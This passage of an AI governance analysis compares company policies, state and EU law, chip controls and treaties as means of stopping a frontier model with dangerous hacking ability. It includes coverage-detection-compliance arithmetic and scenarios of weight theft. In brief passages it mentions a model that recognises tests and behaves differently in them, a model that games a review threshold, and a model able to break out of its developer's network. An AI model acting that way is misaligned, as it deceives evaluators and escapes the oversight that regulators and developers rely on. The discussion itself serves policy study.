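| What must the developer do? | Add safeguards during development and before release | Follow its own framework, send the state a summary and publish a risk assessment at release | Nothing new because of the discovery | Stop internal use or release if the agency finds the risk unacceptable |
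| What if it refuses? | A board committee can step in, but no outsider can | California can seek up to $1 million per violation; the EU can impose larger fines and order withdrawal | Penalties cover illegal chip sales, not the release | The government blocks the model, with penalties that the law would have to set |
| Does it affect the rival? | No | Only if the rival offers its model there | Yes, by limiting its chips | No, unless its own government joins |

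### Which differences matter

The company policy applies first, but its effect depends on which company wrote it. OpenAI would immediately have to restrict its own use of a model at the Critical level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. If it concluded that such a model, working inside the company, posed a much greater risk of sabotage than earlier ones, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days, but it could keep using the model. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company policies, but a condition that doesn't mention hacking wouldn't help in this case.

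Even OpenAI's rule might not delay the release. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August warning, after moving paused work on the model to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. A developer with two months to spare could plausibly do the same and still release on 1 May. If the safeguards are good, releasing on time may be the best outcome.

California's law works more slowly. If the developer sent its last summary of internal risks to the state on 28 February, the next would be due in late May, almost four weeks after release. The state might not learn of the danger until 1 May, from the assessment the company has to publish. But SB 53 covers autonomous cyber attacks, so a developer with no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy still has to address the danger in the framework it writes for the state. OpenAI lists cyber offence among the risks in its SB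 53 framework.

If a developer were determined to release the model on 1 May, only the proposed federal law could block the release beforehand. Afterwards, California could sue and the European Commission could order the model off the market.

The developer's staff have to carry out the stop under any of these rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a CSET analysis of five US proposals, found that only California's vetoed SB 1047 assumed developers could shut a model down completely. OpenAI's system suggests that this assumption was reasonable, at least for a model that has not left the company.

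Chip controls can slow the rival without its government's consent, but perhaps not by September, since the rival may already have the chips it needs. The developer should therefore expect a similar Chinese model whatever steps it takes. It could use the six months to let software makers use its model to find and repair flaws in their products. A rule that kept the model from everyone would waste that time, so a regulator should be able to block general release and still allow defensive use.

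### Coverage, detection and compliance

A rough formula separates the ways in which a tool can fail:

chance of stopping a dangerous release = share of developers covered × chance of detection × chance of compliance

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule covers three-quarters of the developers able to build such a model, tests detect the dangerous ability 80 per cent of the time, and a developer that should stop does so 70 per cent of the time. None of these figures looks terrible, but together they would prevent only 42 per cent of the dangerous releases (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42), and more than half would go ahead.

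Company policies mainly improve detection, because a developer's staff see the model first and know it best. OpenAI, for example, now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Raising detection to 0.95 increases the result to 0.50. Legal penalties mainly improve compliance, and raising compliance to 0.95 gives 0.57. Laws can also widen coverage, as can chip records that reveal an undeclared developer. Full coverage gives 0.56. A common rule improves compliance by reducing what a developer loses by stopping. A treaty would extend coverage to the rival.

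If the tools together achieved all three improvements, the probability of stopping a developer would be 1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If four developers were building dangerous models and each was independently stopped with probability 0.9, all four would be stopped only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). To stop all four 90 per cent of the time, a regulator would need to stop each one about 97.4 per cent of the time.

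The developers' failures may not be independent. If all four relied on the same test, they would tend to miss the same ability. The chance of stopping all four models would then be closer to 90 per cent, but when the test failed, four dangerous models would be released instead of one.

The three factors also affect one another. Suppose heavy fines raise compliance from 0.7 to 0.95, but companies respond by looking less hard for abilities that would require them to stop, and detection falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The product is then 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.43, compared with 0.42 before, so the fines achieve almost nothing. A law with heavy penalties therefore needs compulsory tests, preferably by outsiders.

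### If someone steals the weights

Now suppose an intruder copies the weights on 1 April and passes them to the rival. The six-month gap disappears. The rival also skips the training run, so no training threshold or cap applies to it.

The developer's policy and any pause rule still bind the developer, but they don't cover the stolen copy. In the formula, coverage is zero for the thief, so better tests and larger fines make no difference. As Narayanan and colleagues describe it, SB 1047 would have made cloud providers identify their customers and check whether they were training very large models. That check would not have caught a thief who rented chips only to run a stolen model. The bill would at least have required developers to report an accidental release of weights, whereas SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only after someone has died or been hurt.

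The theft also changes the case for holding the model back. Before 1 April, the developer keeps a dangerous tool from attackers by withholding it from everyone. Afterwards, at least one potential attacker has it and the defenders don't, so the developer should probably give software makers and power companies access sooner than planned, even if general release has to wait.

No tool in the table can reliably get the stolen copy back, so preventing theft matters more than responding to it. Narayanan and colleagues found that three of their five proposals assumed developers could prevent theft, and the other two did not address the question. The assumption seems fair for ordinary criminals but is doubtful for a determined state, given RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is not currently possible.

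### If a later model needs a tenth of the compute

Suppose that two years later another developer reaches the same ability with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would cover the new model because it uses twice the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California would not, because the American state laws start to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would also permit the model, but MIRI's much lower cap would forbid it.

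Company policies are less affected because they depend on what a model can do. OpenAI says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework where its own practices go beyond the law. But a policy helps only if the developer has one, and far more developers could afford to train this model. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the original training run would have cost about $140 million and the later one about $14 million. If 20 developers can build the model and the rules cover only the four largest, coverage falls to 0.2. With the earlier figures for detection and compliance, the chance of stopping a dangerous release drops from 42 to 11 per cent.

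The ability might also be less dangerous by then. If software makers have had two years to repair their systems with the first model's help, the same hacking skill should work against fewer systems. Regulators would need to test the model against current defences to find out. But many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates, so they could still be vulnerable.

### Two published comparisons

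In a CSET analysis, Narayanan and colleagues examine what would have to be true for each of five proposals to work. The proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and come from OpenAI, civil society groups, a team of 24 scholars, California legislators and four US senators. All five assume that safety standards are necessary and that developers, users and government must share information. Four assume that independent auditors exist and have enough capacity and access, and four assume that the government has enough technical staff. Their assumptions overlap much less on which techniques work, such as monitoring compute or tracing harm back to a model.

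Narayanan and colleagues conclude that governments can start building what the proposals have in common before choosing between them. That advice is sensible here because competent testers and a secure way to warn the government would help under any of the tools. But if four proposals depend on the same auditors, a shortage will weaken all four. The analysis warns of auditors who lack independence and of policies that overburden the same people. In the worked case, the company, a state and a federal agency might all want the same few specialists to test the model in the same eight weeks.

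The other comparison, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), rates how well six arrangements work, from US sentencing software to nuclear inspections. It uses six dimensions drawn from political theory, including whether an outsider can correct or stop a system and whether the people it affects can contest decisions about it. Voluntary company commitments rate worst, "failing" on four dimensions and "strained" on the other two. The EU's AI Act is "strained" on three and "adequate" on three.

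Companies have one advantage over the UK's AI Security Institute, which is that they are better able to correct or stop a model. The institute tests frontier models but cannot block their release, while a company can withdraw its own. The same was true in the worked case, where the developer could stop the model in seconds if it chose to, but an adviser with no legal powers could only publish a warning.

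METR has examined Anthropic's internal evidence and publicly disagreed with the company, so Rost's claim that nobody outside verifies what companies report about themselves is no longer quite true. GovAI is more accurate in saying that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. A poor rating for accountability still seems fair, because METR cannot impose a penalty.

Rost's most useful point is that disclosure has limits. Forcing a company to publish a trade secret lets outsiders judge it, but publication helps much less if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the published results will be misleading too. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Inspectors can count chips, however, as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, so a treaty that limited compute should be easier to verify than one that limited abilities.

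The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost admits that the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so it is unclear which of the two causes the poor ratings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is rated best, although it has authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices. It can recall a device and agree with a manufacturer in advance which later changes need a new review. An AI regulator could do something similar, for example by approving the model in May on condition that it is reviewed again if its success rate in an attack test doubles. Rost warns that a capable model might learn to game such a limit.

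### Tools that help or hinder one another

A regulator can use compute records to find out who is training a large model, then use tests to find out what the model can do. With notice of the training run, the regulator could have had testers in place before 1 March. Chip controls can also help preserve the developer's lead during a domestic slowdown. If they put the rival nine months behind instead of six, the developer could spend three more months on safeguards before the rival caught up.

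An international agreement could reduce security requirements. Anthropic recommends that developers at its automated-research threshold protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime. Participants in the regime "would not need to be treated as threats". Under this recommendation, American developers would have fewer state hackers to plan for if China joined. But lowering security just because a government has signed a safety agreement would be rash, since that government could still steal a model.

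Keeping information secret for security makes outside review harder, because everyone who sees sensitive details is another person a spy could target. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped giving its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. It also clarified that different outside reviewers may examine different sections, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

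Splitting the review among several people limits what any one of them can leak, but it could hide the danger in the worked case. One reviewer might see how well the model breaks into networks while another sees how the company's own network is protected, and neither would notice that the model could break out of it. A small team with access to everything, working on the company's premises, would be safer, and it could publish its conclusions without the evidence. Anthropic already asks reviewers to say whether a redaction matters to any disagreement they have with the report, which helps readers judge how much they are missing.

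A halt can also interrupt the work needed to lift it. OpenAI had to move its safety research to its new systems before resuming it. A regulator that froze all use of the model on 1 March would likewise interrupt the tests that might justify lifting the freeze. An exemption for safety research, like the one in Amodei's proposed waiting period, would avoid this.

Export controls may make a common rule harder to negotiate. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has reason to suspect that a slowdown is another way to keep it behind. The US could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but that country would gain computing power before anyone knew whether the inspections worked.
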